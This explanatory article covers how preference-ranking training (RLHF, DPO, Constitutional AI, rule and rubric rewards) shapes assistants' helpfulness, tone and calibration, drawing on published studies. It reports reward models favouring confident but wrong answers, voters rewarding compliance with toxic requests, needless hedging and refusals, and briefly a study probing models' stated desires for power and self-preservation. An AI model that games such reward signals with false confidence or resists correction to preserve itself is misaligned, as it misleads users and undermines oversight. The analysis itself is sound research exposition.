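# How preference-ranking training shapes helpfulness, professionalism and calibration in language models

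## Preference rankings, traits and calibration

Preference-ranking training is a stage in making chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Raters, who may be people or language models, mark the better of two answers to the same request. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers more like the preferred ones. OpenAI first used the method at production scale in 2022, to train InstructGPT.

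Raters compare answers on more than correctness, because two answers with the same facts can differ in length, warmth and how sure they sound. After training on many thousands of these choices, a model develops a recognisable manner, including a way of expressing doubt. Readers who cannot check an answer rely largely on that expression of doubt to judge whether to trust it.

### From raw text to an assistant

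Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They adjust its internal numbers (parameters) until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

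"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 text predictor, into InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using roughly 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then switched from writing to ranking, putting between four and nine machine-written answers in order for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made of one prompt and two answers with the better one marked, so four answers give six pairs and nine give thirty-six. Ranking is quick, but a more important reason to prefer it to more writing is that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves, as Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback.

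A preference record contains the question, two responses and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. For example, a user might ask whether it is safe to take two common medicines together. One response says yes, at normal doses. The other gives the same answer but adds that the model is unsure whether it holds for someone who takes both for several weeks. A pharmacist who picks the first response because the doubt is groundless leaves the same record as a hurried rater who picks it because it is shorter.

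Preference datasets often leave out even how strongly raters preferred one answer to another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of the method at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters state the strength of their preferences. They dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a slight preference that survived the cut counted as much as a strong one.

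The developer next uses these choices to train a reward model, usually itself a language model, that gives any answer a single score. It is trained so that the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. Lambert stresses that this one score reflects honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's own psychology and the layout of the screen. In the medicines case, the data include only which answer the rater preferred, with no separate entries for directness or accuracy.

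Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the model, now called the policy. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No one needs to read the answers at this stage, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. To keep the policy from producing strange answers that happen to score well, they added a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's word choices drift from those of the model it started from. A coefficient sets the size of the penalty.

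Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples in its prompt. Contractors who had produced none of the training data judged much the same way, so the tastes of the people who did the ranking don't explain the result. But the ratings still reflect what people like in an answer more than how much a model knows, since the small model presumably knew less than the large one.

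*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, still lists the training stages in the order of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation. Developers vary this process. For example, Bai and colleagues skipped the written demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning, and for part of their project they retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week using new comparisons.

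Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. This works because the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward, a mathematical observation that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) restates. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), developers find DPO far simpler to set up and adjust, and many now use it for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

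In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced part of the human labelling with a model that judged answers against a list of written principles. Developers also no longer rely on preference training alone. In *Lecture 13* of the same course, Lambert calls it one part of post-training, which covers everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Other parts reward the model for a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. An assistant's manner can therefore have several sources, and nobody can tell from the manner alone which one was responsible.

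### Traits, and traits as readers perceive them

A trait is a pattern in a model's manner that holds across many prompts. A single curt reply does not make curtness a trait, but curt replies to cooks, programmers and grieving relatives alike do.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked several models what HTTP stands for. Every model answered correctly, so a test of knowledge would have scored them all the same. But the version of GPT-4o inside ChatGPT used more bold type and more emojis than the version OpenAI sells to programmers, and Google's Gemini wrote a longer answer than either.

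Their definition of a personality trait is narrower than the one above. They count any characteristic that distinguishes one model's answers from those of other models and that people do not usually regard as a capability. This works well for comparing products, but it excludes any habit that every model shares. If all assistants sounded surer than they should, comparing them would not reveal this overconfidence, which is a good reason to define a trait by its regularity across prompts.

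A perceived trait is the impression readers form of a model from the answers they see, since they cannot directly observe what it does across thousands of prompts. An answer can seem well researched without being so. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying is not helpful and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The raters still often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Clicking the links would have revealed the problem, but the researchers had not expected raters to do much fact-checking.

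The reward model can inherit this weakness. In one test, a user asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant apologizes for not knowing and suggests a search engine. In the other, it gives a short, fluent essay that puts the total number of electors at 270, when the total is 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model scored the essay far higher. This example gives little evidence of how often such errors occur, because it was the worst case in the test set and Anthropic's researchers had written the essay by hand, while the reward model had trained only on machine-written answers. The essay's polish gives the user no hint that the figures need checking, though one could argue that a mostly sound essay with wrong figures is still better than an apology.

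### Two words without an answer key

Developers use "helpful" to mean roughly that an answer does what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues include both following instructions and working out what the user meant when the instructions are unclear. They left the unclear cases to the raters' judgement, but they note that raters are not the users who wrote the prompts and can only guess what those users wanted. Bai and colleagues went further and largely let raters decide what "helpful" means.

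Agreement among raters was modest. Pairs of OpenAI's training raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters on only about 63%, where chance would give 50%. Disagreement alone does not prove that there is no right answer, since people also disagree about arithmetic when one of them makes a mistake. But they can settle that dispute by redoing the calculation, and there is no similar way to check whether three paragraphs or one served a beginner better.

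"Professional" is harder still, because the standard changes with the conversation. In 2022, OpenAI's raters used a rough proxy, marking yes or no whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant. OpenAI (2025) gives fuller guidance in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. It asks for the tone of a colleague rather than a close friend, in replies that a user could show to a teacher or a doctor. If a user opens with "Hello.", OpenAI approves a polite offer of assistance and rejects "Yo! What's up?" If the user opens with "yooooooooo", it approves "Yo! What's up?" and rejects the same polite offer as too formal.

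No list of professional sentences could exist, because whether a reply is professional depends on how well it fits the request. The examples also describe an aim. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems, so how closely a given model follows it has to be measured.

### Calibration

Unlike helpfulness or professionalism, confidence can sometimes be checked against known answers. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. What counts as the model's confidence depends on where it is measured.

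One measure of a language model's confidence is its token probabilities. Before it writes each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the question is multiple-choice, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter B. This is harder with a free-form answer, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and the probability is spread over all of them. Most users never see these probabilities.

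Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states in its answer, as a number ("80% sure") or in words ("almost certain"). Because the model generates this statement like any other text, it need not match the token probabilities, and preference training can change it as readily as the rest of the answer's wording.

Hedging means using phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", which signal doubt without saying how much. A model can hedge without reason. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults. A model can also fail to hedge when its token probabilities are close to even. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends everyday phrases of this kind and advises against percentages unless someone asks for them, so in ordinary use people mostly see uncertainty expressed as hedging, at least if OpenAI's models behave as intended.

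The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. The gap is 30 points. It gives ten more at 60% confidence, and again six are right, so there the gap is zero. Each group holds half of the answers:

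ECE = (10/20 × 30) + (10/20 × 0) = 15 points

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are not useful. If the model had put 60% confidence on all twenty answers, twelve of which were right, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped the user tell which eight were wrong.

OpenAI asks its models to answer questions directly and avoid excessive hedging, but to be more explicitly cautious where a mistake could do serious harm. It ranks a confident right answer highest, above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer lowest, below a hedged wrong one. By that ranking, the direct answer in the medicines pair is the better of the two if its "yes" is correct for this user, and the worst possible outcome if it is not. A rater without pharmacological knowledge cannot tell whether the "yes" is correct.

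Even a rater who could tell whether an answer is correct would be unable to judge calibration, because it shows up only over many answers and raters mark one pair at a time. A model that is right nine times out of ten at 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a rater who sees only the confident wrong answer will reasonably mark it down.

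## How raters decide close cases, and what written rules do instead

Developers give raters written instructions, which are enough to decide the easy pairs. In a close case, both answers fit the instructions, so the rater has to use their own judgment. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published what they asked of their raters, and these instructions show how much was left to the raters.

### What the 2022 instructions asked

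For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. A helpful answer, for instance, addresses the question the user meant to ask and does not assume that "football" means American football. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. Contractors could reverse that order if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. They had to decide for themselves what counted as "much" and "slightly". For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

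When OpenAI collected the training data for InstructGPT, it had raters put helpfulness first, but its evaluation instructions set different priorities. In the medicines pair from the previous section, a rater who puts helpfulness first has good reason to choose the plain yes over the answer that adds a doubt. A rater following the evaluation instructions would have to ask whether the doubt makes the second answer more truthful.

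Bai and colleagues asked Anthropic's raters to imagine a different person, a friend or an expert in the subject. Their longer instructions consist largely of worked examples. If a user wants the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, a quote of $317 is "a terrible response", because the model has no access to fares. A rough guess of a few hundred dollars, with a warning that the model cannot look up the price, is better than a bare refusal. On important or sensitive questions, raters were to look for more humility and for encouragement to seek expert advice. This guidance favours the hedged answer in the medicines pair, although that answer doesn't send the user to a pharmacist either.

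Raters can see whether an answer expresses doubt, but they often can't tell whether the doubt is justified. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their instruction to raters to reward "epistemic humility", which the reward model then picked up. They did not test this by retraining the model without the instruction, but the explanation fits the limits on what raters could check.

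The modest agreement among raters gives a rough idea of how much the instructions left open. OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Anthropic's 63% is not directly comparable, because it measures agreement between researchers and raters. Anthropic chose its regular raters mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not test whether they agreed with anyone. When it had raters review one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A low score can therefore reflect hard material, and a developer who dismissed raters for disagreeing could lose the people who work on the close cases.

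In 2022, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money, so most disagreements never came to light. Later projects often collect several judgements of each pair or use an AI judge. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support human agency, compared human and AI raters. It had 468 online workers assess 900 responses, with about five assessments per response. OpenAI's model o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average worker agreed with the other workers' mean score at only 0.320. The researchers did not treat the workers' scores as the truth, and they tended to side with o3 when they reviewed the disagreements. An AI judge may be more consistent than human raters, but it will also apply any bias it has consistently.

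### Why comparing is easier than scoring

Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. A rater comparing two answers only has to notice a difference, whereas a rater scoring one answer out of five for helpfulness needs a fixed idea of what each score means and has to apply it consistently. Writing a definition of helpfulness is harder still, because the writer has to anticipate answers that no one has produced yet.

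In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters first score two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. The raters then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, allowed no ties because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences.

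Raters usually preferred the answer they had scored as more helpful. But they also showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so a comparison can detect differences that a five-point scale misses. Some of these differences may be unrelated to helpfulness, since two equally helpful answers can differ in correctness or length. Raters also preferred the second answer on the screen slightly more often than the first (41.6% to 36.5%). This could be a habit of the raters, or stronger models could have written more of the second answers.

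Many of the closest cases never reached the reward model. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three were far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly. The researchers had removed much of the disagreement before calculating the higher figure, so it doesn't show that raters agree that well. By the researchers' percentages, raters still had only a slight preference in more than two in five of the remaining pairs.

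The choice between scores and comparisons made little difference to the reward models. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the best model trained on scores reached 93.0 and the best trained from scratch on comparisons reached 92.7, or 91.5 without data on the strength of each preference. Training on the raters' written reasons did not help. A model trained to write a reason before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may work out the reasons better than raters can explain them. However, they had only about 6,600 examples. The raters also wrote their reasons in free form, and more structured explanations might work better.

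### Ways of writing the standard down

DeepMind's 2022 chatbot Sparrow could search the web and learned from both comparisons and rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) splits the goals of helpful, correct and harmless dialogue into 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand on its own. For example, Sparrow should not make threats, claim to have a body or repeat itself unnecessarily.

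The researchers collected two kinds of judgement. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies, and their choices trained a preference reward model. In the other, a participant received a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then reported whether Sparrow had broken it. These reports trained a rule reward model, which estimates how likely a conversation is to break a given rule. Reinforcement learning then used the scores from both models. After training, participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

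Constitutional AI hands the judging to a language model. Among their motives for it, the researchers behind *Constitutional AI* wanted to make the governing principles more transparent, and to change the objective without collecting new human labels. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, set out the procedure for pairs:

1. A model writes two answers to a question.
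2. A second model receives the question, both answers and one principle picked at random from a short list, and has to choose A or B.
3. The researchers read off the probability it gives to each letter.
4. They train a reward model on those probabilities.

When the AI judge finds a pair close, the data can record the preference as, say, 55 to 45, where Anthropic's human raters would have recorded a plain win for one side. The developer can change the standard by rewriting a sentence in the principles and running the judge again. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) stresses that anyone can read the principles, whereas large-scale human feedback leaves a model's values implicit.

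OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a more detailed scheme for refusals, which starts from the instructions that researchers would otherwise write for human raters. In a simplified version for requests that the model must refuse, an answer gets 7 points if it briefly apologises and says it cannot help. It loses one point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and a refusal that contains forbidden content gets 1. OpenAI broke such instructions into propositions about an answer and fitted a function that turns them into a reward. It then combined this reward with the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

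Suppose the helpfulness model gives the plain yes in the medicines pair 2.0 points and the hedged answer 1.8. If a rule adds 0.3 to any medical answer that states its limits, the hedged answer wins by 2.1 to 2.0. If the rule adds only 0.1, the hedged answer loses by 2.0 to 1.9. The rule's wording is the same in both cases, so someone who reads only the rule cannot tell which answer the training will reward.

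In 2025 and 2026, researchers used rubric rewards to extend this approach to open-ended questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, each worth some number of points. An AI judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the total points become the reward. For the medicines question, the criteria might include a maximum daily dose, a warning about prolonged use and advice on whom to ask. Because a rubric applies to a single question, its criteria can be far more specific than Sparrow's rules. But every new prompt needs a new rubric, and developers often have a language model write them, so the rubrics reflect that model's standards for a good answer.

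### When a rule and a comparison disagree

One of Sparrow's rules forbids medical advice and any impression of medical expertise, and requires Sparrow to suggest a doctor instead. If the medicines question is a request for advice, both answers break this rule because neither mentions a doctor, yet comparing them still produces a winner. A third answer that said only "I can't advise on this, please ask your doctor" would fully obey the rule, but a rater who wanted to know about the medicines would probably rank it last.

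The rule also has an exception for general questions about biology and medicine. A rater who thinks the medicines question is general would pass both answers. Applying a rule therefore takes judgement too, but the rater judges what kind of question it is instead of which answer is better.

Glaese and colleagues may have seen this conflict in their results. When people tried to make Sparrow break its rules, training had not made it better at keeping five of them, including the medical rule. They suggest several causes: Sparrow often found convincing search results on medical topics, they had collected less data on these rules, and many of the raters who chose between replies had never done the rule task. Those raters may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it. If so, the comparisons rewarded some answers that the rules penalised. The researchers did not test these explanations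 separately.

### What rules miss and what comparisons hide

The case for written rules is that people can predict what they require and check whether a model has followed them. The Sparrow study by Glaese and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Raters judged the same dialogues against specific rules and against one general rule, which banned any statement that could be considered harmful. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule. A reward model that checked each rule separately also detected violations better than a single general harm classifier trained on the same dialogues.

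But specific rules cover only the problems their writers anticipated. When participants tried to get the chatbot to make harmful statements of any kind, at least 19 of 566 dialogues (about 3%) contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. The gap was small for this chatbot, given that participants were trying to elicit harm. It would presumably be wider for an assistant that also writes code and handles people's email.

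Rules of this kind also apply to one conversation at a time, so they cannot reveal a fault that shows up only across many. After reinforcement learning, Sparrow answered "I don't know" much less often, and its accuracy on a set of questions where that was the correct answer fell from 87% to 65%. Comparisons have the same limitation, and since Sparrow was trained on both, the result doesn't show which caused the change.

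Comparisons let a rater judge a case that nobody foresaw. But the rater's standard stays unwritten, and a small group can set it for everyone. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. OpenAI chose its 40 or so contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the contractors' judgments partly reflected the researchers' taste.

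Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI checked whether their reward models had merely learned the quirks of individual raters. They divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they learned was common to the whole pool. The test cannot show whether people outside the pool share those tastes, because all five groups had come through the same hiring process and worked for the same company.

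### One broad principle or many specific ones

A broad principle might combine the strengths of both approaches, since people can read it and it applies to cases nobody foresaw. Kundu and colleagues tested this at Anthropic by training two reward models. They trained one with principles against five specific traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. They trained the other with only the idea of doing what is best for humanity, worded in nine ways. They then gave both models questions with one risky and one harmless answer.

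The broad principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits and reasonably well on most. It was weak on insistence on having an identity of one's own, where it led the model to favour the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers attribute this to the trait's looser connection to the good of humanity. Tone and professionalism are probably even less connected to it, so a broad principle would give little guidance on them, though the study did not test this. The broad principle also worked on the tested traits only in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so size is probably less of an obstacle now.

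Kundu and colleagues found that training policies on the broad principle also affected their manner. They asked each policy what it would do if others wanted to take away something essential to its survival. The policy trained on the broad principle alone typically replied that it was not designed to advise on such matters and recommended trusted human experts, although no written principle called for this. A second policy, whose reward model had also learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, answered the question and ruled out deceptive or harmful action taken only to survive. Crowdworkers rated it almost as helpful and harmless as a policy trained with specific principles about harm.

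The main objection to broad principles is that the model has to interpret them itself, a point *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes up from Kundu and colleagues. The model relies on training data that represent some perspectives better than others, and the resulting bias is hard to detect before release. This weakens the claim that a constitution is open to inspection, because people can read "do what's best for humanity" and still not know how the model will apply it to a close case. Preference records have a similar limitation, since they don't show why the rater chose one answer.

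Specific principles are easier to check, at least in theory. But *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained with a constitution follows any particular principle in it. Guo and Wolfe's Model Spec evaluations (2026) address the same question for OpenAI's models.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make the model harder to manipulate. But it mainly worries that rules can't cover every situation, and that a model may follow a rule even when doing so no longer serves the rule's purpose. It therefore reserves absolute rules for a few cases where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons.

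Anthropic also argues that a narrow rule can affect more than the behaviour it covers. In its example, a model is trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this is not in the user's interest. The model might then learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. Sparrow's medical rule seems open to the same criticism, although the Sparrow experiments did not test for this effect.

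Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for how it differs from a human. The standards Anthropic lists include being honest about one's confidence and knowing the limits of one's expertise. OpenAI's raters had to imagine a similar figure, a customer assistant, in 2022, but here the model is supposed to imagine the professional.

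OpenAI's Model Spec sorts instructions by who can override them. A few rules hold whatever a developer or user asks for. Much of the guidance on style is a default, which a user can change by asking or sometimes just by the way they write, so the approved greeting changes with the user's opening line. Under each principle, OpenAI gives examples with one approved reply and one rejected reply, which are in effect preference pairs that come with the reason for the choice.

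## Which traits common preference datasets reward

Preference records leave out the rater's reasons, but researchers can still look for patterns in which answers won. Most of their findings come from five public datasets. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare two models' answers to a question and vote for one. HH-RLHF contains the comparisons Anthropic published from its 2022 project. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations, many on contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. In Community Alignment, people chose among four answers a single model had written to reflect different values. The Reddit dataset treats upvotes on users' comments as preferences.

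### Turning choices back into principles

Constitutional AI starts from written principles and has a model produce choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ran this backwards. They started from the choices and looked for a short list of principles that would let a model reproduce them:

1. A language model sees a pair and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
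2. A clustering program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often its verdict matches the rater's.
5. They drop principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or do not help, and keep the best few as the constitution.

On 65 pairs not used to write the constitution, GPT-4o agreed with human raters about as often with the constitution as without it. This is weak evidence because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the raters' choices, so the researchers reversed every label and repeated the test. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% with one. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the result depends on which model applies the principles.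 Several different constitutions could also fit the same choices, so a good fit doesn't prove that raters had those principles in mind.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, also asked a model for reasons, using GPT-4o to explain 18,319 LMArena votes. They sorted its 4,469 distinct reasons into categories, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of the reasons. GPT-4o cited clarity for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. These reasons are all respectable, and a model may well favour such reasons when explaining a stranger's vote. Fifty people who saw the same kind of votes usually picked GPT-4o's reasons over random ones, but they were also guessing why strangers had voted as they did.

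### Features that vary and features that raters favour

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) worked in three steps, identifying how the answers in a dataset differ before looking at which ones raters chose.

They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a numerical record of their differences, but people can't read it. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct this record from a few features. It had 32 features per dataset and used about four for a typical pair. With so few available, each feature tends to capture one recurring kind of difference, and its sign shows which answer has more of that trait.

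Next, GPT-5 examined five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model used that phrase to label 300 other pairs. If the labels did not correlate with the feature's values, the researchers discarded the feature. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32 features per dataset.

The last step was a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning:

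P(A wins) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, σ converts any number into a probability, and α is the intercept. The coefficient β measures the effect of the feature, and γ accounts for the effect of length, so β isn't inflated just because a feature appears in longer answers. Movva and colleagues convert β into an average change in predicted win rate, which is easiest to read as percentage points.

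The first two steps find the features on which the answers in a pair differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. Only the last step uses the raters' choices. It finds expressed preferences, the features that also predict which answer won. Raters can only choose between the answers they see, so if both answers in every pair sounded equally confident, a reward model could not learn from their choices whether to favour confidence.

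PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the traits a dataset can reward depend on the source of its answers. Both projects gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers, so their style was fairly uniform and they differed mostly in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Community Alignment therefore offers little data for teaching a model when to decline a question.

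On average, predicting choices from the features gave 67% of the improvement over guessing that a reward model trained on the same choices achieved. The share was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF. The features therefore miss much of what decided the HH-RLHF comparisons, which is a reason for caution about findings from that dataset.

Movva and colleagues also compared their features with the principles from inverse constitutional AI, using the top ten from each method in each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were broader and missed some preferences, such as LMArena voters' liking for headings and bold type. But some principles still helped to predict choices when the researchers combined both sets in one regression, so the two methods partly complement each other.

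### Measuring the strength of a trait

*Feedback Forensics*, by Findeis and colleagues, used a fixed list of 40 traits. For each pair of answers, an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which one showed more of each trait, or marked the trait as irrelevant. The paper then measured how often raters had chosen the answer with more of each trait.

Suppose the judge compares formality in 1,000 pairs and finds a difference in 500 of them. Raters chose the more formal answer in 300 of those 500, or 60%. Guessing would give 50%, so Cohen's kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2. The researchers multiply kappa by the share of pairs in which the trait was relevant, and call the result strength:

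strength = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

Strength ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near zero can mean that raters did not care about a trait or that it rarely came up. The table distinguishes these two cases for 10,000 LMArena conversations from mid-2024. Its win rates are derived from the kappa values Findeis and colleagues published.

| Trait | Pairs in which it was relevant | Win rate of the answer with more of it | Strength |
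|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| Length | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Formal language | 46% | 53% | 0.03 |
| Casual language | 12% | 60% | 0.02 |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |
| Refusing to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 |

Refusals lost about seven times in eight, but they have the same strength as admitting limits because few answers were refusals. Strength also isn't adjusted for answer length, so the figure for formatting may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. For both reasons, a strength of 0.10 is not comparable with a 10-point change in win rate from the other study.

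The AI judge was more reliable on some traits than on others. One of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of answers for ten traits without seeing the judge's verdicts. When both marked a trait as relevant, they picked the same answer 86% of the time on average. They agreed 80% of the time on which answer was more confident, but only 61% of the time on which was more factually correct, so the judge's verdicts on accuracy deserve little weight.

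### Helpfulness as layout and compliance

Movva and colleagues found that raters favoured direct answers and structured formatting across the datasets. In LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 points with length held constant. In Community Alignment, being concrete and practical raised an answer's win rate by 36 points, while using prose instead of a list lowered it by 48.

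A preference for lists need not be a superficial bias. One Community Alignment rater chose a plan for a bike tour because the list made the route easier to follow. But raters differed more on lists than on any other feature tested, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model that scores a response the same way for everyone would go against the taste of that 18%.

Raters disagreed more sharply about refusals. In LMArena, answers that refused a request lost 31 points, the largest effect in the dataset. In HH-RLHF, answers that went along with a violent or illegal request lost 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built around safety, answers that fulfilled a harmful request lost 34. Developers often mix several datasets for training, and Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

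In the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. Some voters may also have been punishing needless refusals.

To test how these votes affect a reward model, the researchers trained a small one, based on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on the LMArena data and evaluated it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2. It scored the safe answer highest only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained it again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on mathematics, following instructions or the other skills tested.

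This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the labels changed the reward model. Still, the improved reward model failed more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers did not train a policy. Reversing labels also replaces the voters' judgement with the researchers', which is easier to defend for toxic requests than for matters of tone.

LMArena uses the same votes for its public ranking of models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the reversed labels, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

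### Professional manner depends on the occasion

PRISM raters favoured a neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language, which raised an answer's win rate by 9 points. Reddit users favoured informal language or slang by 7 points. PRISM's raters were questioning a chatbot about contentious subjects, while Reddit's users were reading one another's comments, so the results don't show how far each preference reflects general taste rather than a sense of what suited the occasion.

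Voters' preferences on LMArena seem to depend heavily on the task. Findeis and colleagues sorted the conversations by topic and found that formal language had a strength of 0.14 for résumés and cover letters, −0.08 for professional emails and about zero for song lyrics. Voters also preferred concise emails (0.10) but not concise résumés (−0.06). These figures are less certain than those for the whole dataset because each topic has far fewer votes. They fit common experience, though, since a stiff email to a colleague can seem less professional than a plain one.

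The average preference for formality in LMArena is close to zero, at 0.03. To predict what voters wanted in each case, a reward model has to learn how the preferred tone depends on the kind of request.

The two studies seem to disagree about informality on LMArena. Movva and colleagues report that voters strongly preferred an informal tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis, while casual language had a strength of only 0.02 in *Feedback Forensics*. The strength is low partly because the trait rarely came up. When one answer was more casual than the other, it won 60% of the time. The studies also used different samples, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as those about mathematics and programming, where jokes are presumably less welcome.

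### Doubt, confidence and evasion

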